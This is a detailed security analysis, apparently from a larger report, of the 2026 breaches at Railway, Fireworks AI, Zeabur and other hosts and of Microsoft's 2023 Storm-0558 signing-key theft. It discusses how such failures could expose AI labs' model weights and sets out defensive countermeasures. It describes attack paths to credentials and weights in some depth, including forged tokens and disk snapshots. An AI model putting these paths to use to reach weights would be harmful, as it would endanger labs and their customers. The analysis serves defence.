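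Most of the attackers were looking for environment variables, the settings a hosting platform passes to a customer's program at startup. These often include passwords and access keys for other services. A platform can store them encrypted, but it has to decrypt them every time it starts the program, so whoever controls the platform's management systems can usually decrypt them too.

Railway, which hosts web applications, has given the most detailed account. It built several customers' programs on the same virtual machine and used software to isolate the builds from each other. On the morning of 20 October, an attacker used an unknown flaw to partly escape one build and read some of the machine's files (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, *Incident Report*, 2026). One file contained a credential that Railway's build servers used to log in to other internal systems.

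Railway had meant this credential only for finishing builds. But the system that scheduled builds trusted any program that presented it, and that system kept records of other customers' builds, including some of their variables. The attacker also used the credential to get a copy of Railway's source code, then had AI agents search it for more weaknesses. The escape had exposed only some files on one machine. The larger loss came from internal systems accepting the credential for work it wasn't meant for, a failure similar to the one in Entra ID.

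An alert reached a Railway engineer six and a half hours after the escape. The company replaced the credential that afternoon and reopened builds, believing it had contained the attack. The attacker found a second way in, and Railway removed them the next morning, about 26 hours after the escape. By then the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of customers' workspaces, or about 100,000. Two days after the attack, investigators still couldn't tell which values the attacker had recovered, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026).

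Railway therefore told all customers, in *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026), to replace every key they had stored with the company, and asked AI providers to revoke the keys on their side. It had also paused all deployments, so customers could cancel an old key but couldn't yet deploy their program with the new one. Some must have had to choose between leaving a possibly stolen key active and taking their service offline.

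Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, had two intrusions. In early October, someone used the company's internal credentials to read secrets that a small number of customers had stored for evaluation jobs, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's notice. On 23 October, criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' development machines. The next day they reached those machines through the provider and ran their own program on them, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

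Fireworks at first reported only the loss of secrets. By 9 November it had added customers' account and billing information to the list. For a limited set of accounts, it also listed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese report describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights. So at least one of these attacks reached model weights, though apparently those of customers' models still in training and not a frontier lab's.

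Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of the affected customers, and its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the dates. Fireworks first contacted Notion on 2 November, nine days after the second intrusion, and said that the intruders had accessed a small set of data. Notion investigated and found only synthetic test data. It disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November, but neither step could protect data that had already been taken. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have customer data after all, and on 8 November Fireworks confirmed the final list, which included transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI.

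Other customers lost data through keys they had given to Fireworks. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data in a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. Cursor, a coding company, had given Fireworks a key to a storage bucket with records of its coding agents' work. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in Cursor's extension store. Cursor inherited the key theft from Fireworks, but leaving credentials in the records it shared was its own mistake.

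According to Read and McCarthy, Zeabur, a Taiwanese hosting company, and Lightning AI, a platform for building AI models, both traced their incidents to stolen credentials. The Zeabur breach exposed 321,810 accounts, according to Lojo's *Zeabur Breach Exposes 321,810 Accounts* (2026), and the company is closing because of it. A hacker offered to sell 612 gigabytes of what they called Zeabur's complete data, including source code and cloud management keys. Zeabur's founder said the attackers had mainly targeted environment variables and there was no evidence of a bulk leak, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *Zeabur資安風暴延燒！暗網驚見612GB「完整資料」打包開賣*. Ray Wang, an AI expert quoted in the same article, thought the hackers might have the customer database and the damage could be worse than the company had stated.

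An intruder who breached OpenCode, which makes a programming assistant, may have reached the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys of 1.4% of the users of the company's hosted service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). OpenCode blamed a "legacy system". Users who ran OpenCode only on their own computers weren't affected, because the company had never received their keys. Deleting an exposed key from the hosted service didn't make it safe, because a copied key works until the AI provider revokes it.

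The incident at Brev, NVIDIA's service for renting GPU machines, lasted from 4 to 20 October. It may have exposed the SSH keys to customers' virtual machines, according to a Tom's Hardware article that Read and McCarthy link to. The investigation found no evidence that anyone misused the keys, and by 2 November NVIDIA hadn't published how the intruders got in. For an AI lab, this would be the most worrying loss of the group, because an SSH key lets its holder log in to the machine itself, which may have model weights on its disk.

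### What the thieves did with the keys

Wiz tracked two stolen keys belonging to large organisations, which one of the hacked companies had been using on their behalf. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone tested both in a one-minute sweep of keys from several organisations. The test sent one request to Claude Fable 5.1, which failed, then one to the older Opus 5.5, which worked. For the next few days, a small program sent 14 to 120 requests a day on each key, apparently to check that it still worked.

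The thieves began using one key heavily four days after it was stolen. Over thirty hours they used it to make about 800,000 calls to models on Amazon Bedrock, or more than seven a second, and about 90% succeeded. The key's settings allowed requests to data centres in any region, so the thieves spread their calls across regions and rarely hit a rate limit. The organisation inherited the risk of theft, but it had chosen the key's settings, and narrower ones would probably have reduced the bill. It could also have cancelled the key during the first four days if anyone had told it about the theft.

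Read and McCarthy picked these two cases as examples, so they may not be typical, but other figures suggest that the costs are real. Railway, which has an incentive to play down its own breach, puts the unauthorised AI use on its customers' keys at roughly $740,000, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach...* (2026). Greig reports that Google's incident responders, who also sell their services to victims, have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day and up to $1 million in total at a single organisation.

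The thieves wanted access to models, and they can profit from it in at least two ways. They can resell it to people who want cheap AI, or use it for distillation, which means training a rival model on large numbers of another model's answers. Railway believes its attacker planned to sell keys for distillation, and OpenCode also connected its breach to a distillation attack. Neither has published evidence of who the final buyers were.

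Stealing a key to a model is much less serious for a lab than stealing the weights. Someone with a key can only send requests, the model's safeguards still apply, and the lab or cloud provider can log the requests, limit them and cancel the key. A thief with the weights escapes these limits and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Distillation makes a stolen key a little more serious, because the thief can train another model on the answers to copy some of the original's abilities, but this takes a great many answers and the copy is usually imperfect.

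But the attackers' methods would have worked for other secrets too. A platform keeps the key to a storage bucket in the same list of variables as the key to a model, and decrypts both in the same way. Read and McCarthy mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency using keys stored at Railway. If a lab's engineer had put a small internal tool on one of these platforms and given it a key to the lab's checkpoints, the same breach could have exposed weights. A foreign intelligence service would probably have noticed that key, even if criminals looking for quick money did not.

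### Large clouds and small hosts

The October breaches don't establish that a lab can avoid most of this risk by renting only from the largest clouds. None of the twelve companies on Wiz's list is a large general-purpose cloud, although Brev belongs to one of the world's most valuable companies. But small platforms far outnumber large clouds, and the attackers were looking for places that kept many customers' model keys in one store. A month of attacks on such places isn't a reliable basis for comparing how often each kind of provider gets hacked.

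In both Entra ID and Railway, an internal system accepted a credential for a use its designers hadn't intended, and customers could neither see nor correct the mistake. Microsoft's larger size didn't prevent the mistake, and it made the possible damage far greater. Railway's attacker reached at most 1.85% of its workspaces, while Mollema's method would have worked on nearly every organisation that used Entra ID.

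Providers differ mostly in how likely a break-in is and how well they handle it. A large cloud can afford full-time teams to look for intruders and for variants of a reported flaw, as Microsoft did after Mollema's report. Railway's engineers worked around the clock but still reopened builds too early. Zeabur won't survive its breach, so its customers have to find a new host while they replace their keys. However, Railway published a detailed account of its failures within three weeks, whereas Mollema complains that Microsoft hasn't disclosed how many of its services still use Actor tokens.

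Small hosts also tend to hold more long-lived keys, which are more dangerous if stolen than temporary credentials. A program inside a large cloud can often get a credential from the cloud that expires within hours, so there is no lasting key to steal. A program on Railway that calls Anthropic's models or opens a bucket at Amazon usually needs a long-lived key, which Railway has to store. Large clouds store such keys too when their customers use services elsewhere, but a small platform's customers can hardly avoid using outside services.

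Small hosts often rent from other providers, and their customers then inherit the risks of both. Fireworks' second intrusion started at its cloud provider and exposed customers' data. A lab that moved a job from a large cloud to a small host that runs on that cloud would still have the large cloud's risks, plus the small host's.

A frontier lab probably keeps most of its weights with the large clouds and with specialised GPU hosts such as CoreWeave, Nscale and Lambda. These hosts fall between Azure and Railway in size and experience. None of the three is on Wiz's list, which is mildly reassuring. But the October attackers wanted keys they could sell within days, so a host's absence from the list is weak evidence that it could resist someone who wanted weights.

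## The 2023 theft of a Microsoft signing key

Before an email service opens a mailbox for someone who presents a login token, it should check four things. The token's signature must match its text and a public key the service trusts. That key must belong to an issuer with authority over the user's account. The token must name this email service as its audience, so that nobody can use a calendar token to open a mailbox. Finally, the token must not have expired.

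In May and June 2023, a hacking group used forged tokens to get into Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations. The group had a genuine Microsoft signing key, so the signatures were valid. It wrote the tokens itself, so it could fill in the right audience and a future expiry time. Exchange Online didn't check the issuer. Only that check could have exposed the forgeries, because the key belonged to Microsoft's login system for consumers, while many of the tokens named employees of governments and companies.

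It also had no list of genuine tokens to compare the forgeries with. Sophos' *Microsoft hit by Storm season* explains that signatures are meant to make such a list unnecessary, since it would need constant updates and could leak.

Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 (Antique Typhoon since August 2024). Its *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) concludes with moderate confidence that the group is based in China, and notes that the group's activity matched Chinese office hours. The fullest account of the intrusion is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US government panel of officials and private security experts, and it interviewed 20 organisations, including Microsoft, several victims and Microsoft's main competitors.

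### How an old consumer key opened government mailboxes

Microsoft runs two login systems with separate signing keys. The consumer system, which covers personal accounts such as Hotmail, is more than 20 years old. Entra ID, then called Azure Active Directory, came later and covers organisations.

A company can limit the harm from a stolen signing key by replacing its keys regularly, a practice called rotation. Microsoft had automated rotation in its enterprise system and intended to do the same in its consumer system, but had not yet done so. Staff replaced consumer keys infrequently and by hand, then stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for aging keys still in use.

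The stolen key dated from 2016. Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed this because of unexpected difficulties strengthening the consumer key systems. The key's certificate expired on 4 April 2021, according to Wiz's *Compromised Microsoft Key*. Microsoft's systems no longer used the key to sign new tokens, but its public half stayed on the list of keys that services trust, so those services kept accepting its signatures for two more years.

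The theft would have endangered only consumer accounts if Microsoft had kept the keys for its consumer and work login systems apart. In September 2018, however, it started publishing a shared list of public keys, because customers wanted applications that accepted both personal and work accounts. A service that uses the shared list has to check which login system each key belongs to. Microsoft documented this requirement but didn't add the check to the library it gave developers for verifying signatures, according to its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023).

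Microsoft's email developers switched to the shared list in 2022. They assumed that the library validated tokens fully, so they didn't write an issuer check. From then on, anyone with the 2016 key could forge a token for a work mailbox. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* points out that if Microsoft's own developers misunderstood the documentation, some of its customers probably did too.

Storm-0558 forged a token in a victim's name and presented it to Outlook Web Access, the browser version of the email service. An internal interface there exchanged it for a genuine access token for Exchange Online. Because of a second flaw, the interface also accepted tokens it had issued earlier, so the intruders could keep their access by exchanging old tokens for new ones. Their scripts downloaded messages, attachments and whole conversations through proxy servers, some of them near the victims so that the traffic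 would look ordinary.

Microsoft doesn't know when the group discovered that a consumer key worked on enterprise mail. It told the Board that the group might have found out by trial and error in test accounts. Wiz suggests that the group could instead have noticed the missing check in the library's public source code and guessed that some developers wouldn't have added it themselves.

### What the intruders took and how the State Department noticed

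The Cyber Safety Review Board counted 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts among the victims. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and they read the mail of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and of Nicholas Burns, the US ambassador to China. The first six compromised State Department accounts that investigators identified included those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's visit to Beijing.

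The group could have used the key and the Exchange Online flaw to open almost any mailbox on the service worldwide. Microsoft believes the group chose few targets to reduce the risk of being noticed.

These counts are fairly reliable for the period that Microsoft's logs cover. Microsoft's systems had stopped signing tokens with the 2016 key, so investigators could search for tokens with its signature and know that each one was forged. But Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. The earliest known access was in mid-May, and the Board heard that the intrusion may have started earlier, so the number of victims could be higher.

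The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that compared the applications reading the department's mailboxes with the usual pattern. The alert used a detailed access log that Microsoft supplied at the time only to customers with a premium licence. The alert went off on 16 June 2023. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been normal, but the staff investigated and called Microsoft the same day.

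Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the log, and the Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail. CISA later reproduced the intruders' method, except for the forgery, and concluded that they couldn't have avoided leaving entries in the log. A customer that had the log and read it carefully therefore had a good chance of catching them. The State Department was such a customer, and nobody can tell how long the intrusion would have lasted if it hadn't been.

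Microsoft at first suspected that malware on the victims' devices had stolen genuine tokens. On its advice, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days collecting devices from British victims, but the effort turned out to be useless. Microsoft's analysts then found that the intruders' access didn't match any token in Entra ID's records. They considered whether someone had stolen an enterprise signing key, and finally noticed that tokens for enterprise accounts were signed with a consumer key, a combination that no Microsoft system produces.

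The Board's report dates this discovery to 26 June, but it also gives 24 June as the day on which Microsoft invalidated the stolen key. Microsoft would then have cancelled the key two days before learning that anyone was misusing it. For the earlier date, the Board cites an anonymous source and Microsoft's published analysis, but that analysis gives a different sequence:

| Date in 2023 | Step, according to Microsoft |
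|---|---|
| 26 June | Outlook Web Access stops renewing the tokens that the intruders were exchanging |
| 27 June | Outlook Web Access rejects tokens signed with the stolen key, which ends the access to enterprise mail |
| 29 June | Microsoft finishes replacing the key |
| 3 July | Microsoft blocks tokens already issued for the affected consumer accounts |

Independent evidence from Wiz supports the later dates. It compared archived copies of Microsoft's public key list and found that the key disappeared between 27 June and 5 July. The 24 June date is therefore probably either an error or a reference to a narrower step that the Board didn't describe. By Microsoft's dates, forged tokens could still open enterprise mailboxes for 11 days after the State Department's call, and consumer mailboxes for up to 17. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken the department's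 data on 21 June, in the middle of that period. Logs later showed that they had first got in on 6 June.

### The unexplained theft

Microsoft has never established how or when Storm-0558 got the key. Its main lead is an earlier break-in by the same group. In April 2020 Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks, a 5G technology company. It believes Storm-0558 had already compromised an Affirmed engineer's computer when Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate account and let the computer connect to its network. The intruders copied a login token and used it to pose as the engineer. They were in the network between April and August 2021 and looked for documents about Azure's management and Microsoft's identity systems.

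The group's interest in identity systems makes a connection between the two events plausible, but Microsoft told the Board that it had no direct evidence of one. Microsoft connects them mainly because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its corporate network, though the group may have carried out others undetected.

Investigators drew up 46 hypotheses about the theft. One was that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it, and another was that an attacker had a quantum computer powerful enough to calculate the secret key from the public one. For each hypothesis, a team tried to prove that the theft had happened that way, that it could no longer happen, and that Microsoft would now detect it. This work was still continuing nine months after the discovery. Microsoft considered an insider unlikely and had found no sign of one.

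On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had finished its technical investigation and published its findings. According to Microsoft, a consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a crash dump, a copy of the program's memory that engineers use to find the fault. The software should have removed secrets from the dump, but a timing bug left the key in it. Staff moved the dump from the isolated signing network to a debugging area on the ordinary corporate network, where scanning tools did not detect the key. Storm-0558 later compromised an engineer's account that had access to this area. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft itself, but called this "the most probable mechanism".

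Microsoft had never found a crash dump with the key in it. In November 2023 it told the Board that it had realised soon after publication that the explanation was inaccurate. It did not correct the article until 12 March 2024, more than six months after publication and after repeated questions from the Board.

In the correction, Microsoft also withdrew its claim that the timing bug had let the key into the crash dump. The bug affected whether a dump could leave the signing network, not what was in it. Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that mistakes by its staff had let the key out of the signing network and that the intruders had found it through the engineer's account. This may be right, but it is now a guess without the evidence that had made it convincing.

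The public record hasn't improved since. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not updated its article since March 2024, and BTW Media's *Microsoft Storm-0558 and the signing key failure* also describes the route of the theft as unknown.

Without the crash-dump explanation, the date of the theft is also more uncertain. In its September 2023 response to Microsoft's article, Wiz calculated that the group might have had the key for more than two years before anyone noticed, but it was counting from shortly after the April 2021 crash. That starting point no longer has a basis. Microsoft created the key in 2016, so the group could in principle have had it for longer, although the key would have opened enterprise mail only after the 2022 change.

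The uncertainty mattered to customers because a provider that doesn't know how a key was stolen can't be sure the same method won't work again. Microsoft replaced all its consumer keys and moved the new ones to the better-protected store it used for enterprise keys. It believes these changes block the routes it considers possible. But the Board noted that Microsoft hadn't resolved whether the group had also obtained other keys or sensitive data. Customers who believed the September article would have thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

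### The Board's judgement of Microsoft

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and judged that the company had given too little priority to security investment and risk management. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors oversee an overhaul of that culture.

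The best support for this judgement is that Microsoft had several separate chances to prevent the intrusion. If it had continued to replace consumer keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up an alert for old keys, the 2016 key would have been useless in 2023. If its email developers had checked the issuer, the thieves could have opened only consumer mailboxes. The Board accepted that each failure might be understandable on its own.

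The Board also gave weight to the group's history. Google had linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the hackers who carried out Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies, and the 2011 theft of secrets from the security company RSA. Those hackers had looked for the source code of login systems and the places where companies kept their keys. Microsoft therefore had more than ten years' warning that capable spies wanted this kind of key. The Board found that the other large cloud providers had redesigned their identity systems in response.

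This comparison is weaker evidence than the findings about Microsoft. The Board based its descriptions of Google's, Amazon's and Oracle's protections on meetings with those companies, which compete with Microsoft and had an interest in looking better. None of them had just undergone a comparable break-in investigation, which might have revealed old keys and missing checks in their own systems. The Board had good evidence that better protections were feasible, but less evidence of how consistently the competitors applied them.

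The Board also faulted Microsoft for its delay in correcting the crash-dump article. Microsoft had told the Board that the errors were "not material", but the Board disagreed because customers had relied on the article to judge their own risk. The Board also noted a separate intrusion that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024. A group that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read senior Microsoft employees' email and reached some of the company's source code and internal systems.

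There is some evidence that Microsoft responded to the criticism. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board as the National Security Agency's director of cybersecurity, reports in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (Joyce, 2024) that he has seen the company work hard to replace outdated technology and improve its basic security. But the overhaul was far from complete by July 2025, when Mollema found that an old Entra ID interface didn't check which tenant a token came from.

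### The dispute over what else the key could open

Microsoft's first statements described a key that opened email. On 21 July 2023 Wiz published research suggesting that it could open much more. Its researchers had identified the key by matching the fingerprint that Microsoft published to an entry in the archived key lists. They then worked out which applications used a list with that key on it. Microsoft's login service sorts applications by who may use them, so the answer depended on the type:

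| Who may log in to the application | Could the stolen key forge a login? |
|---|---|
| People with personal Microsoft accounts | Yes |
| People with personal or work accounts | Yes for personal accounts; for work accounts only if the application didn't check the issuer |
| Employees of any organisation | Only if the developer had wrongly used the shared key list |
| Employees of one organisation | No |

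Applications that used the first version of Microsoft's login protocol were also safe, because they didn't rely on this key. Wiz said the affected applications included SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and customers' own applications with a "Login with Microsoft" button. It estimated that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable.

Some of this risk wouldn't count as inherited. A developer who had read Microsoft's documentation carefully would have checked the issuer, so if an application accepted a forged work login because it lacked that check, the developer was partly at fault, even though Microsoft's library made the mistake easy. But even an application with perfect code would have accepted forged personal logins, because the consumer key was the right key for those accounts.

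A Microsoft spokesperson called many of the claims in Wiz's research "speculative and not evidence-based", according to The Record's *Microsoft disputes report on Chinese hacking*. In a statement to CRN for *Microsoft Cloud Breach*, the company said it had not seen anyone carry out the "hypothetical attack scenarios". Yet Wiz had thanked Microsoft's team for helping to make the article technically accurate. The article's author, Shir Tamari, says in CyberScoop's *Microsoft downplays damaging report on Chinese hacking its own engineers vetted* that the engineers corrected his analysis and that "eventually they approved everything". Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, calls the research "unimpeachable" in the same article.

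Wiz and Microsoft were mostly arguing about different things. Wiz had analysed what a thief could do with the key, and Microsoft answered with what it had seen this thief do. The evidence supports Wiz on what a thief could do. Eight months later, the Board also found that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft applications and on other companies' applications that relied on Microsoft's logins. CRN reports at second hand that one of Wiz's founders told reporters such a key gives access to "almost any app – as any user". If he did, he went too far, because Wiz's own research had found that large groups of applications were safe from this one.

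It is harder to establish whether Storm-0558 used the key on anything besides email. Microsoft told the Board it was confident the group hadn't, based on extensive log analysis and direct tracking of the group. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft denies Chinese hackers could have cracked its cloud services too*, Microsoft also pointed out that the group changed tactics once the key stopped working. This suggests that the key had been valuable to the group, but it doesn't show which services the group had used it to access.

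Microsoft's confidence is reasonable for its own services in May and June 2023, a period for which it had recent logs and knew what to look for, but less so for other companies' applications. A forger can create a token without contacting Microsoft, so only the application that receives the token can record its use, and Wiz found that most applications didn't log which key had signed a token. Williams doubted that either the developers or Microsoft had the records needed to settle the matter. Even Microsoft's logs cover the years before May 2023 poorly. The lack of any known victim outside email is therefore only moderate evidence that there were none.

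Some applications may also have remained vulnerable after Microsoft replaced the key. Developers often keep a local copy of the key list so their software doesn't have to fetch it at every login. An application with an old copy would keep trusting the stolen key until someone refreshed the copy, and Microsoft couldn't do this on customers' systems.

### What such a key could get from an AI lab

If a frontier lab had kept its email on Exchange Online in the spring of 2023, Storm-0558 could have read every mailbox in the company, including those of its directors and security staff. Requiring a hardware key at login wouldn't have helped, because a forged token lets the intruder skip the login. Neither Microsoft nor the Board describes any setting that a customer could have used to block the forged tokens, so the lab would have inherited this risk in full.

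A lab's email is worth stealing because it can reveal research results, plans for the next model, known weaknesses in the lab's security, and which employees can reach the weights. Using another email provider would have protected only part of it, because recipients also have copies of the messages. If the lab had emailed Raimondo, for example, the intruders could have read the message in her Commerce Department mailbox.

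The lab's documents would have been less exposed. Wiz included SharePoint and OneDrive among the affected products because they accept personal Microsoft accounts. But the intruders could have opened a company's files only if those products, like Exchange Online, wrongly accepted a consumer key for a work account, and nobody has shown publicly that they did. Customers' conversations with the lab's chatbot might have been easier to reach if the lab let people log in with personal Microsoft accounts, because an intruder could then have logged in as any of those people and read their past chats.

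The stolen key probably did not give direct access to a lab's model weights. Weights are usually kept in cloud storage or on the disks of training machines, and copying them requires a token that the storage service or the control plane will accept. Neither Wiz nor the Board showed that Azure's storage service or control plane accepted consumer keys for work accounts. Internal tools that admit only the lab's own employees are of a type that Wiz found to be safe. In this respect, Mollema's flaw in Entra ID was worse for a lab than the stolen key, because it led to full administrator rights over everything the lab had in Azure.

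Storm-0558 could still have tried to get to the weights through the mailboxes. People email each other passwords and access keys, and many services will email a reset link to anyone who claims to have forgotten a password. Microsoft's *Storm-2949 turned compromised identity into cloud-wide breach* (2026) describes attackers who used compromised identities to take data from an organisation's Microsoft 365 applications and its file-hosting services. They did not use a stolen signing key, but someone who can forge tokens for a mailbox starts from a similar position.

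Whether a spy who can read a lab's mail could also steal its model weights depends largely on the lab. If its storage accepts only short-lived credentials and requires a hardware key that can't be reset through an email link, the spy may learn where the weights are and still be unable to copy them. If an engineer once emailed a colleague a permanent access key to the checkpoints, the spy could copy the weights within days. That theft would result partly from a risk the lab inherited from Microsoft and partly from its own mistake in emailing the key.

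A stolen enterprise signing key would be much more dangerous. An intruder could use it to forge tokens for the lab's own administrators, including for applications that admit only its employees. If the control plane accepted those tokens, the intruder could order a snapshot of a disk and read the checkpoint from it. Weights stored in Amazon's or Google's cloud could also be at risk. Many companies let employees log in to those clouds through Entra ID, and the clouds would then accept the forged tokens too.

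Microsoft reported that the theft didn't affect its enterprise keys, and the group's behaviour supports this. The group wouldn't have needed the flaw in Exchange Online if it had an enterprise key. When Microsoft blocked the consumer key, the group went back to phishing for the mailboxes it had just lost, which would be strange if it also had an enterprise key. An intelligence service might save such a key for a more important target, so this doesn't rule out a second theft. Still, the group's behaviour is stronger evidence than anything Microsoft has been able to publish about how the first theft happened.

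## How providers limit what one stolen key can do

Providers can't rule out the theft of a signing key, but they can limit what a thief can do with it. That depends on how many customers the key covers, how long other systems keep accepting it, and whether a token it signs is enough by itself to get in. The key that Storm-0558 used in 2023 could open almost any mailbox on Exchange Online. Services still accepted it after about seven years, and they required nothing beyond a correct signature.

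After investigating that theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended eight countermeasures to all cloud providers. Each was already in use at one or more large providers, so the Board knew they were feasible.

### The eight countermeasures

If a provider uses a separate key for each customer, someone who copies one customer's key can forge logins for that customer only. This helps less if the provider stores all the keys together, because an intruder who can copy one may be able to copy thousands.

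A key meant for one group of accounts can still open others if some service doesn't check which group it belongs to. The Board therefore wanted all of a provider's services to check tokens with the same software library. Microsoft had used several, which also complicated the repair in 2023. But if a shared library lacks a check, every service that relies on it lacks the check too.

Automatic rotation limits how long a stolen key works. The Board suggested replacing keys about once a month and monitoring the rotation system itself, so that somebody notices if it stops.

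Isolated key storage makes theft less likely, though it doesn't change any of the three quantities. An intruder can't copy a key out of a hardware security module, and can use the key to sign tokens only while inside the provider's systems. The Board accepted that traditional modules may not be practical for very large systems.

If a provider records every token it issues, a valid signature is no longer enough to get a token accepted. The provider gives each token a unique number and stores the number in a database, and a service looks it up before accepting the token. A forged token fails because its number isn't in the database. However, every use requires a lookup, and logins may fail if the database does. The Board also noted that the method doesn't work for other companies' services that rely on the provider for logins. An AI lab's internal tools are often services of this kind, so a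 forged token might still give access to them.

Bound tokens work only for a particular request or session. In one version, the user's program creates a pair of keys, and the issuer writes the public key into the token. The program must then sign each request with the private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Binding protects much less against someone who has the issuer's signing key, because they can create a new pair and write its public key into a forged token. If tokens had been bound in 2023, the main benefit would have been that investigators didn't need to search for stolen genuine tokens.

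The other two countermeasures help a provider notice forgeries. If the logs link every token to the login that produced it, a token with no matching login is suspicious. A provider can also put a hidden marker in its genuine tokens and raise an alarm when a token arrives without it. The Board thought such an alarm could probably have stopped or exposed the 2023 intrusion without the State Department's help. It also warned that an attacker might discover the marker and copy it.

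### What 30-day rotation would achieve

Suppose a provider replaces its signing key every 30 days and its tokens last 24 hours. A token issued at the end of day 30 has to work until the end of day 31, so services accept the old key for one extra day and then reject it. A thief who copies the key as soon as it comes into use can forge logins for at most 31 days. If the theft is equally likely at any time during the 30 days, the thief can use the key for 16 days on average.

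This limit holds only if services stop accepting the old key, because a thief can write any expiry date on a forged token and so isn't bound by the 24-hour lifetime. Microsoft's services accepted its 2016 key for at least 2,369 days, even assuming the key was created on the last day of that year. That is 76 times as long as in the example.

If the group copied the key in 2021, as Microsoft suspects, monthly rotation would have made it useless before the email developers introduced their mistake in 2022. But rotation doesn't stop an intruder who remains in the signing system and can copy each new key, or one who has used a forged token to create an administrator account and no longer needs a key. It probably wouldn't protect a lab's weights from a recently stolen key either, because copying a one-terabyte checkpoint can take a few hours, far less than the 31 days between rotations.

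### Google, Amazon and Oracle

Google told the Board that it had rebuilt its identity system to rely as much as possible on tokens that it keeps a record of. It still uses some tokens that services check by signature alone, but these now expire sooner. It also rotates keys automatically "where possible". A thief with one of Google's signing keys could therefore forge only unrecorded tokens, and for a shorter time.

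Amazon Web Services avoids bearer tokens for requests to its cloud and gives each user or role a secret key instead. The customer's software doesn't sign with the secret directly. It derives a narrower key from it, roughly as follows, where H is a one-way function that mixes a key with a piece of text:

signing key = H(H(H(secret, date), region), service)

The customer's software signs each request to Amazon with a key derived from the customer's secret. Someone who steals this derived key can't work out the secret from it, and can use the key only for one date, region and service. Someone who intercepts a signed request can only repeat the same action, which Amazon designed to be safe to repeat. But Amazon has to derive the same key to check the signature, so it needs to store customers' secrets or keys made from them. An intruder who reached that store could impersonate many customers.

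Oracle requires each customer to have its own key pair and to sign every request with the private key. Oracle needs only the public key to check the signature, so a thief who copied Oracle's list of keys couldn't use it to sign requests. The customer has to protect the private key, so part of the inherited risk becomes the customer's own. An intruder in Oracle's control plane might still be able to register a new public key in the customer's name.

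For a lab that stores weights with one of these providers, Oracle's design seems to protect best against theft of the provider's keys. Google's is easier for people who log in through a browser, because they don't have to look after a private key. If a lab's engineers log in through an outside identity provider, Amazon's design doesn't protect the lab from a thief who has that provider's signing key.

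### Microsoft's reforms and who can check them

Microsoft launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) set targets for much of the Board's list, including rotating keys automatically, storing them in hardware and having each key cover fewer accounts. The company also promised that all its applications would use standard libraries and that all logins would use recorded tokens.

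By September 2024, Microsoft had moved the keys for its consumer and enterprise login systems into hardware modules that replace them automatically (Microsoft, *Securing our future*, 2025). An intruder could still try to take over the service that uses those modules to sign, so Microsoft then moved the consumer signing service to virtual machines with encrypted memory. In April 2025, it was still moving the enterprise service (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing*, 2025).

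The standard library took longer to spread. In September 2024 it covered more than 73% of the tokens that Entra ID issued for Microsoft's own applications, according to TechTarget, and by April 2025 Microsoft put the share at 90%. These percentages count tokens, so a busy application counts for much more than an old interface that few people use. But an attacker needs only one service with a missing check, and that service may well be an old one.

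Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives as complete, three as nearly complete and twelve as having made significant progress. The programme had 28 objectives in April 2025. If it still has 28, the other ten had not made significant progress three years after the intrusion. The report also describes Azure Integrated HSM, a security module built into Azure's servers. Such a module could help where a central one would be too slow. Microsoft has published the module's firmware, so outsiders can inspect it.

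All of these figures come from Microsoft. The Board had asked CISA to check every year which countermeasures the large providers used and to publish the results, including any refusal to answer. Those results would be a much better basis for a lab's decisions than a company's own percentages. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

Outsiders can check key rotation because providers have to publish their public keys. Anyone who saves a copy of Microsoft's list each day can see how often the keys change and whether an old one remains, much as Wiz did with archived copies in 2023. But the list doesn't show where Microsoft keeps the private keys or which services look up tokens in a database.

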